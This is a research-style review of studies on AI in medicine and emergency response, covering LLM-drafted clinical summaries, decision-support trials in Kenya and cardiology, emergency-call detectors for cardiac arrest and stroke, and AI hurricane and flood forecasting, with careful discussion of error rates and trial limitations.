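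Clinicians use these models in three main ways:

| Use | What sets it off | What the clinician receives |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising the record | A stage of care, such as discharge from hospital | A draft to correct and sign |
| Answering a question | The clinician asks | Facts or advice on that question |
| Reviewing a plan in the background | The clinician completes part of the record | A warning, but only if something looks wrong |

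### Errors in summaries

Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports a test of GPT-4's summaries of 100 randomly chosen emergency visits in San Francisco. Only a third of the summaries were free of errors. Reviewers found made-up information in 42% and omissions of relevant facts in 47%. Made-up information was most common in the plan section, and omissions were most common in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. Most errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7, but the reviewers judged three errors capable of causing permanent harm or worse.

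GPT-4 is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The rates also depend heavily on what the researchers count. If 2% of sentences contain an invention and the errors are independent, a 25-sentence summary has a 40% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁵). A developer could accurately describe the same tool as 98% reliable per sentence or 60% reliable per summary.

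In a London trial, AI drafts of discharge summaries posed lower safety risks than summaries written by rushed doctors, and clinicians were willing to sign the AI drafts, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*. Spangler (2026), in *Study*, reports that researchers at Stony Brook University found AI wrote simpler and more concise plans for care after hospital than doctors did. AI drafting saved barely three minutes per note, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Discharge Summaries Cut Physician Cognitive Fatigue*, although the doctors also reported less burnout.

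Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes errors that reviewing doctors missed before the summaries reached patients, so a doctor's signature does not guarantee that a draft is correct. Omissions are probably harder to catch than other errors, since a doctor who did not treat the patient may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### A correct summary that misleads

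*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that AMIE, Google's experimental medical system, made because the reports it received of patients' heart tests were undated. One patient's two scans gave different values for the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. AMIE concluded that one value must be wrong, but both were right because the patient had received treatment between the scans.

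A version with invented figures shows how the same omission could affect a doctor's plan.

| Entry in the record | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| January: ultrasound, ejection fraction 30% | Yes |
| February: patient starts drugs for heart failure | No |
| June: MRI scan, ejection fraction 48% | Yes |

The summary reads: "Ultrasound shows an ejection fraction of 30%. MRI shows 48%." Both statements are true and would pass a check against the source. A doctor who reads only the summary sees two tests that disagree. She might order a third scan, or she might trust the lower figure and refer the patient for an implanted defibrillator, which doctors consider when the fraction stays at 35% or below despite treatment. Once she knows about the drugs, she can read the same numbers as a sign that the heart is recovering, and the sensible plan is to continue the treatment and check again later.

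Linking each number to its scan report might not help, since the reports may not mention the drugs. To find the omission, an evaluator would have to start from the full record, list the facts that could change the decision and look for each one in the summary. The list depends on the decision, since the February entry is crucial to a cardiologist but matters little to someone treating the same patient's sprained ankle.

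### Answering a clinician's questions

The first randomised trials used written cases instead of patients in care. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. The median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Physicians gained very little from access to GPT-4, even though the model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it.

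A second trial tested decisions about what to do next, such as which treatment to start. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomised 92 physicians, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher. Mitchell (2025) reports in *Better Together* that these physicians also made safer decisions and spent more time on each case. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from thinking for longer.

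Later studies used real patients' records. A study in *Science* in April 2026 tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, according to M3 Global Research. The model received only the information physicians had at each of three points between arrival and admission, and overall it diagnosed more accurately than two experienced physicians (Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026)). Its lead was largest on arrival, when information was scarce, and it was right or nearly right in up to 81.6% of cases at admission, as EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports. This emergency comparison did not test whether doctors would have diagnosed better with the model's help.

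O'Sullivan and colleagues had nine general cardiologists assess the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. One cardiologist assessed each case with the help of AMIE, a language model, and another assessed it without. Specialists who did not know which assessments had been assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of assisted and 37.4% of unassisted assessments. The specialists preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. They seemed to prefer assisted assessments because these were more complete, although they criticised some for excessive detail.

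The cardiologists reported that AMIE made up information that was probably significant in 6.5% of cases. They could often get the model to correct itself by questioning it, but this requires a user who knows enough to suspect an error. The study used old records and did not affect anyone's treatment, so it provides good evidence about clinicians' accuracy but no evidence about effects on patients' health.

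More thorough advice can also cost more. Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose, according to Xi (2026) in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*.

### AI Consult, from a button to a background check

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide much of Kenya's primary care. At Penda, they had to press a button to use the first version of AI Consult, and did so in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations. The model's advice followed local guidelines in 99% of them and included made-up information in 3.4%.

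The reviewers also found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. By contrast, the tool reduced only about a fifth of the risks already present in clinicians' own notes. Harmful advice may be easier to accept when it agrees with the clinician's existing plan, though the review cannot establish this. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

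Penda's earlier audit of 100 responses found none that were unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of that size would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing none. The two sets of reviewers therefore probably used different standards. For example, the later reviewers counted omitting a serious alternative diagnosis as harmful.

The second version runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore, so it is close to a passive display. Red is an interruptive alert that opens a window the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her plan.

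Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain why timing was so important. Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Clinicians also waited to see whether a warning would appear, until the developers added the green tick. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomised trials of medical AI and likewise concluded that the success of prediction and decision-support tools depends on how well they fit into staff's work.

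### The 2025 study

In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the new version. It ran silently for the others, so researchers could see which alerts they would have received. Korom and colleagues compared almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

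| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction afterwards | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 14% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% | 14 |

The last column covers the period after the first month. During that first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved nearly as often as clinicians in the comparison group, whose alerts were silent. Penda then began coaching the clinicians with the tool and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. Their share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the comparison group's remained at 40%. The results therefore reflect both the model and Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it.

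The graders saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones (a median of 600 characters by the end, compared with 490), so some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping. This could explain much of the gain in history-taking, but it explains the fall in inappropriate prescriptions less well, since a longer note does not change which drug was prescribed. The graders were also strict. Judging by the figures, they found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. They often disagreed, and their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only fair.

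When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about 38% of patients answered. Patients' reports are also an imperfect guide to the quality of care, since those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medication.

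One infant in the group with the tool died after a visit for vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but alerts did not display reliably that early in the rollout, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice created a new danger. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

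### The randomised follow-up

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was patients' health, measured by treatment failure. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

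Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably reversed because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients had a clinician with the tool and 401 did not, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where a larger share of patients had a clinician with the tool, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

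The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A diagnosis that might change one child's life would also barely alter an average over thousands of patients with coughs and fevers. Michigan Public (2026), for example, describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credited AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

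A benefit could have been lost in the trial because clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red-alert responses mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow it justified in 28% of cases, so most of the unjustified decisions must have been ones where the clinician did not act fully on sound advice. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

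Clinicians with the tool still wrote better notes, and the odds that experts rated their treatment plan as appropriate were 71% higher. The trial found no clear change in specific treatments, such as antibiotics for fever, but the numbers for these were small. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15-cent fall in spending on antibiotics.

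### Newer studies with patients

Google has since tested AMIE in a primary care clinic, where it took patients' medical histories by chat. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the results in October. Physicians watched all 98 conversations and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The true rate of conversations that need a safety stop could still be as high as 3%. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company, so it supports further testing but cannot show that patients did better.

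Large trials take longer to run than new models take to develop. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial in primary care would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths. Trials in intensive care need far fewer because deaths are much more common there. The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup plans to randomise 1,000 intensive care patients in a trial described in *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*. The model is ChatGPT-5, according to the workgroup's *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*. The trial's main outcome is medical errors, although the researchers also intend to examine what happens to the patients.

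## AI that listens to emergency calls and assists dispatchers

Emergency dispatchers cannot see the patient and rarely have a medical record. They must work out what is wrong and what help to send from what a frightened caller tells them. Software can analyse the call as it happens and alert them to something they may have missed. Researchers have studied cardiac arrest more than any other condition, partly because a dispatcher who recognises it can talk the caller through chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. Dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025).

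### From the caller's words to the dispatcher's screen

When a dispatcher asks whether a collapsed patient is breathing, the caller may say yes when the patient is gasping, which can go on for minutes after the heart has stopped. Callers often do not know what they are seeing. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* (2021), an English study of call recordings, quotes phrases such as "I can't tell if he's breathing" and "taking the odd breath". In *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* (2025), 69% of patients reported to be breathing were in cardiac arrest, but the study covered only calls that dispatchers had already treated as cardiac arrests. The share among all patients reported to be breathing must be far lower.

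Most systems turn the audio into text before analysing it. Researchers measure transcription errors by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies published since 2021. In one of them, the best of three speech models had an error rate of 42%. In another, which used simulated French calls, a model trained on similar calls had an error rate of 16%, compared with 36% for OpenAI's general-purpose Whisper model.

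The error rate does not show which words are wrong. Transcribing "he isn't breathing" as "he is breathing" counts as one error but reverses the meaning. Accents, background noise and distressed speech may make such errors more likely, and translation can introduce more. Lee and colleagues report that the cardiac arrests that one detector missed in live use often involved misleading descriptions, reports of normal breathing or language barriers.

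A transcript also leaves out the caller's tone of voice. Newer systems process the audio directly and could in principle use that tone. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four such systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play a 911 dispatcher who calls back after a dropped call. The caller cried but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four systems closed the call as routine in all five attempts, just as they did with a calm caller. Yet three of the four reliably identified the distress when asked about it directly. When instructed to pay attention to the voice, the systems mentioned the distress more often, but they kept the line open in only one of 40 further attempts.

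Accents caused similar trouble. When Bartelds and colleagues asked where a speaker's accent came from, three of the four systems mostly named the country the speaker was talking about. The test was small and used synthetic voices, though human listeners could hear the distress in them. The systems also made the decision themselves. The weakness matters less when a system only advises a dispatcher, who can still hear the crying, unless the dispatcher comes to rely on a written summary of the call.

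Once the software has transcribed the call, a classifier estimates how likely a particular condition is. It can also use information that the caller does not mention. In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) combined transcripts with patients' hospital histories and prescriptions. On recordings of 2,980 Norwegian calls, their model had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 79.6%. Operators had missed 14 of the strokes. The model detected six of these from the words alone and nine with the records added, but 14 cases are far too few to establish how much the records help.

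In this test, 54% of the model's alarms were correct, but strokes made up 23% of the calls. The centre in Bergen handles about 56,000 emergency calls a year and the area has about 650 stroke patients, so strokes make up closer to 1% of actual calls. At that rate, only about one alarm in 25 would be correct. Iversen and colleagues have not yet compared the model with operators or tried it during live calls.

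Finally, the software shows an alert on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher can then ask the caller to watch the patient's chest for breathing, start giving instructions for chest compressions, send a different crew or ignore the alert. The EU's AI Act classes this software as high-risk.

### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service from September 2018 to December 2019. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. The software updated its estimate of the likelihood of cardiac arrest every second, and when it flagged a suspected case, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The alert was conspicuous but did not block the dispatcher's other work. Dispatchers who accepted it were to send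 an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

The software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. Most of the flagged calls did not involve a cardiac arrest. The researchers excluded these afterwards, along with calls in which someone had already started resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
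| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. On its own, however, the software detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests among all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers.

### How a better detector can fail to help

An alert can improve recognition only when the software detects an arrest that the dispatcher would have missed. Such calls were scarce in the Copenhagen trial, where dispatchers who could not see the alerts still recognised 304 of the 336 flagged arrests. Visible alerts could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, less than the ten-point gain the researchers had planned the trial to detect. The observed gain of 2.6 points may be real, but a trial would need roughly 1,700 arrests in each group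 to have a good chance of confirming it.

The alerts also saved very little time. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who did not see one. Dispatchers with visible alerts recognised 296 arrests but started resuscitation instructions in only 206 calls.

Dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts. Only 0.7% of calls concerned a cardiac arrest, so even with a specificity of 97.4%, just 17.8% of the alerts were correct. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software also gave no explanation. A dispatcher who had just heard that the patient was breathing received a warning that was usually wrong and had nothing to check it against. Alert fatigue may also have led dispatchers to disregard alerts, but the trial did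 not establish why they did so.

Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more lights-and-sirens responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. This would have increased such responses by only 2.7%, which a service with spare ambulances might well accept.

The Copenhagen software predates today's speech recognition, but the evidence on newer detectors is still mostly about how the software performs on its own. Lee and colleagues describe a detector in live use that recognised 86% of cardiac arrests, after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. Of the 18 studies in the review, 11 developed new models, but none of the 11 tested its model on independent data. Only two of the 18 were randomised trials.

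### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

Besides the Copenhagen trial, the review includes a Swedish one that found a modest benefit. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested software that helps when several low-priority patients are waiting and one ambulance becomes free. The software uses the forms and notes that nurses complete during the calls rather than the audio, so a nurse has already interpreted what the caller said.

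The dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest estimated risk. The dispatcher consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and chose which patient would get the first ambulance. The choice counted as correct if that patient had the highest NEWS total, a score based on the vital signs that ambulance crews later measured.

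Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with the marking and 62.5% without it. Picking at random would have been correct in 55.7%, so the software nearly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance. With the marking, they took a median of 96 seconds from the comparison to sending the ambulance, compared with 202 seconds without it.

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the highest-risk patient in 80.9% of cases when they could see the marking and 54.0% when they could not. The software probably influenced them more than the Copenhagen alerts did because they had asked for the comparison when they had to choose, and because following the advice did not require an extra ambulance. They made less use of a colour that showed how confident the software was. They followed high-confidence and low-confidence recommendations about equally often, although the high-confidence ones were correct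 78.5% of the time and the low-confidence ones 67.4%.

This evidence is fragile. The odds ratio for a correct choice was 1.28, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63. Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning the procedure that fills in missing vital signs can change whether the result is statistically significant. They stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may have repeated the comparison when no marking appeared. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high. The trial also did not show that patients recovered better.

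Language models might make similar comparisons. In a test with written scenarios, also covered in the review, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics in 76.5% of all cases and in 93.8% of the cases where the paramedics were unanimous. It therefore agreed less often in the difficult cases that divided the paramedics, where a dispatcher would most want a second opinion.

### The rest of a dispatcher's work

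Both trials judged dispatchers on one decision at a time, but dispatchers at a working desk must divide their attention among many. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) studied the desk that sends specialist critical care teams to patients across Wales by helicopter or car. A clinician and an allocator monitor nearly 2,000 calls a day and send a team to about 15 incidents. A researcher spent over 50 hours learning how the desk works and about 50 more in meetings and discussions, then recorded the pair's interactions by hand for 22 hours.

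For each call, the pair first decide from a single line of text whether to open the details. They then decide whether to seek more information, for example by listening in or calling a crew at the scene, and finally whether to send a team. They open more than half of all calls but question someone at the scene in fewer than 2%.

Seeking more information on one patient takes time away from the others. On a quiet day the pair can look into cases they would have to pass over on a busy one, so the right choice depends on what else is happening. This makes it hard to train a model on past decisions. Training on outcomes is also hard, because the records seldom show whether a patient who did not get a team would have benefited from one.

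Several staff reported listening to one call, discussing another and scanning the list for more at the same time. The list can hold 250 calls, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen, and calls change position as new details arrive. When both people are busy supporting teams in the field, they can go from a few minutes to over half an hour without looking at the list, and then have to work out what has changed.

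The pair keep each other informed by talking, and the researcher counted an interaction about every two minutes. Nearly half were updates on the general situation, such as when a team would be free. They gave each other about three times as many of these updates as they asked for. Much of what they share is not in any database, such as which hospital is short of space, which team has an equipment problem and what the nearest ambulance crew can do. Entering all of it into a computer would take attention away from patients.

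Clinicians also use sounds that a transcript might omit. If a baby is crying in the background of a call about a choking child, the clinician will want to ask whether that baby is the patient, because a crying child is able to breathe.

Staff strongly preferred to limit AI to the early steps, and Wilson and colleagues propose adding a simple score to the existing call list. The study did not test such a score, and an earlier feature gives reason for caution. The service once let call-takers flag suitable cases for the desk, but removed the feature because it produced many false flags and missed many suitable cases.

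### From the dispatcher to the crew and the hospital

Information can also change after it leaves the dispatcher. *From 911 to Hospital* draws on interviews in the summer of 2025 with 25 American ambulance clinicians, who recounted real incidents. Nineteen described messages being distorted on the way from caller to dispatcher to crew. One said the category "injury major" could mean a hurt toe or an amputation, and that calls for abdominal pain had turned out to be cardiac arrests. Another described hearing on the radio that a patient was unresponsive, then reading seconds later that the problem was seizures. Crews therefore assess each patient afresh when they arrive.

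People at the scene do not always have good situational awareness. Interviewees described tunnel vision, where they miss other information because they are concentrating on urgent treatment. Colleagues elsewhere may also understand the situation differently. One clinician in a remote area wanted a helicopter for a critical patient but had to relay the findings through someone else, and a paramedic who had not yet arrived said not to send it.

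At the hospital, the crew must report, often from memory, how they found the patient, what they think is wrong and what they have done. Details can be lost if the crew forgets them or the radio fails under a bridge. Hospital staff may also not listen. One paramedic described being told "waiting room" on arrival and having to argue that the patient's condition was serious.

The interviewees suggested that AI could transcribe speech throughout the response and record the time of each treatment, so they would have less to remember at the handover. One emergency medical technician said that some dispatch programs already use AI to interpret callers or fill gaps, but that it ends up asking "really basic questions". The study did not evaluate any tool. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees worried that AI would add to their mental load or distract them, and one did not want to talk to a patient while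 staring at a phone.

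## Hazard forecasts and damage maps

AI forecasts of storms, floods and fires can help county emergency managers make decisions before anyone calls for help, such as when a river is rising. Damage maps can help after an earthquake, when people in the worst-hit streets may be unable to call.

Forecasts are much easier to evaluate than damage maps. Forecasters can compare each forecast with the actual weather within days. Researchers can check a damage map against inspections on the ground, but it is harder to find out whether anyone got help sooner because of the map.

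### From weather data to a forecast

Traditional and AI weather models both start from current conditions. A traditional model then solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, while an AI model applies relationships learned from past weather. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, most AI models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather from all available observations.

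Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a cyclone model that the company trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. The model predicts a storm's track, peak winds and size up to 15 days ahead. One run takes less than a minute, so forecasters can get an ensemble, which is a large set of slightly different forecasts. DeepMind produced 50 forecasts per storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

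If 200 of the 1,000 forecasts in an ensemble predict hurricane-force winds in a town, the model's estimate of the risk is 20%. The estimate is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that such winds occur about 20% of the time when it estimates a 20% risk. A larger ensemble represents rare outcomes in more detail, but does not correct an error that all the forecasts share.

The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around its forecast track. It sets the cone's width so that two-thirds of its track errors over the past five years would fall inside at each lead time. For the Atlantic in 2026, the cone extends 176 km on either side of the track at three days and 370 km at five. The cone is equally wide however predictable the storm is, whereas the spread of an ensemble forecast can grow when the storm is harder to predict. The cone shows only the probable path of the storm's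 centre, so a town outside it can still have dangerous winds.

Google's river flood model uses rainfall, temperature and other weather data, along with fixed features of the land that drains into the river, such as slope and soil. It predicts a range of likely flows, with probabilities, for each of the next seven days. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested it on rivers whose gauge readings had been left out of its training. Its five-day forecasts of extreme floods were about as reliable as a leading global system's same-day estimates, or more so. Most of the researchers worked at Google, so the company was largely evaluating its own product.

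Emergency managers need to know which streets will flood, so someone has to combine the forecast of river flow with a map of ground heights. A local forecaster may know about factors the forecasting model leaves out, such as a dam operator's plan to release water that evening. The forecaster can also compare the model's output with the latest gauge readings and a physics-based river model.

Traditional wildfire forecasts estimate how dangerous the weather would be if a fire started. They give many false alarms in deserts, which can be hot, dry and windy for months with almost nothing to burn. In *Global data-driven prediction of fire activity*, Di Giuseppe and colleagues (2025) added data on vegetation and possible sources of ignition, and trained models on records of actual fires. The resulting forecasts of where fires would occur gave fewer false alarms. Better data improved the forecasts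 more than a more complex model did.

### The National Hurricane Center's assessment

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast for each storm every six hours. After the season, it compares its forecasts, and those of the models it uses, with its best reconstruction of each storm. In 2025 it used AI weather models in real-time forecasting for the first time. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. The table shows the average errors, converted to kilometres and kilometres per hour.

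| Basin and lead time | Track error, official forecast | Track error, DeepMind | Wind error, official forecast | Wind error, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 58 km | 49 km | 17 km/h | 17 km/h |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 151 km | 123 km | 27 km/h | 27 km/h |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 312 km | 321 km | 38 km/h | 41 km/h |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 51 km | 51 km | 15 km/h | 16 km/h |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 97 km | 84 km | 19 km/h | 24 km/h |
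| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 207 km | 162 km | 26 km/h | 31 km/h |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days, but it was no longer smaller by the fifth day. In the eastern Pacific, it was 22% smaller at five days. The official forecast predicted wind strength better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific, while the two were close in the Atlantic. Over the past three seasons, the NHC's forecasters detected more cases of rapid intensification than the models they compared themselves with. These sudden increases in strength can leave a coast with very little time to prepare.

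The five-day figures come from 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, but many are for the same storm a few hours apart, so the effective sample is smaller. The figures exclude the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones, because DeepMind's model was not yet available. Forecasters could consult the model while writing the official forecast, so the table does not show how the model compares with forecasters working without it.

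### The claim of an extra day

Google DeepMind claims that its cyclone model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives forecasters an extra day. The claim is based on *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). For storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day track forecasts were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026).

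The NHC's figures for 2025 allow a rough check. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's average track error at three days was 123 km. ECMWF's main physics-based model reached that error at about 49 hours, so DeepMind was 23 hours ahead of it. The official forecast reached it at about 63 hours, so DeepMind was only nine hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the same calculation puts DeepMind 38 hours ahead of the ECMWF model and 15 hours ahead of the official forecast.

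An extra day therefore fairly describes the gain over a good physics-based model. But emergency managers receive the official forecast, which already combines several models, and the gain over that forecast was considerably smaller.

Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) also credits the company's model with helping the NHC forecast Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, and claims that the forecast gave communities more time to prepare and evacuate. Slides from NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, indicate that the forecast was accurate. Four days before landfall, the official track was only about 20 km off, and DeepMind's model did as well or slightly better over the whole storm. Neither source measures what people in Jamaica did with the time. Hogsett, then the NHC's science officer, praised the AI forecasts for Melissa but warned against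 judging a model by one storm, because traditional models had done better on others.

The NHC is not fully independent of the model, because its staff helped develop it and Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. They still measured every model's errors in the same way, and the report includes DeepMind's weaker results on wind.

### Right place, wrong strength

Researchers at the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA tested a related DeepMind model, FGN, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a smooth probability map, then checked how much probability it had placed where the storm actually went:

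score = −log(probability density at the storm's true position)

FGN scored better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. Its average score was 12.13, against 13.06 for the ensemble, where lower is better. The scale is logarithmic, so the difference of 0.93 means FGN typically placed about 2.5 times as much probability density at the storm's true position. The researchers left out 12 other storms because too few of the forecasts contained a recognisable cyclone at enough lead times.

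FGN was also better at locating the strongest winds within a storm, but it underestimated their speed. Its ensembles had calibration errors, so its probabilities need correction before anyone bases a decision on them.

The training data probably explain part of the problem with wind strength. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, notes that AI models have generally been trained on a reanalysis in which cyclones are too weak. The reanalysis is also too coarse to show a storm's small, intense core. DeepMind's specialised cyclone model was trained on storm records as well as reanalysis, which may be why its wind errors in the NHC's assessment were fairly close to those of the official forecasts.

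ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second AI model that corrects the centre's AI forecasts by raising the predicted intensity of cyclones. In tests on 2025 storms, the correction cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). An emergency manager who read only the uncorrected forecast might warn the right county but open shelters too weak for the wind.

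### From several models to one forecast

Forecasters combine models because different models make different errors. If two models are equally accurate, and r is the correlation between their errors, the typical (root-mean-square) error of their average is:

error of the average = error of one model × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

Averaging reduces the error by 29% when the models' errors are unrelated (r = 0), but by less than 3% when the correlation is 0.9. Because AI and physics-based models work so differently, their errors are likely to be less alike than those of two physics-based models. Adding an AI model can therefore improve the combined forecast even when it is no more accurate than the others. The corrected consensus HCCA, one of the NHC's main aids, goes further than simple averaging by giving more weight to models with a good record and trying to remove their known biases.

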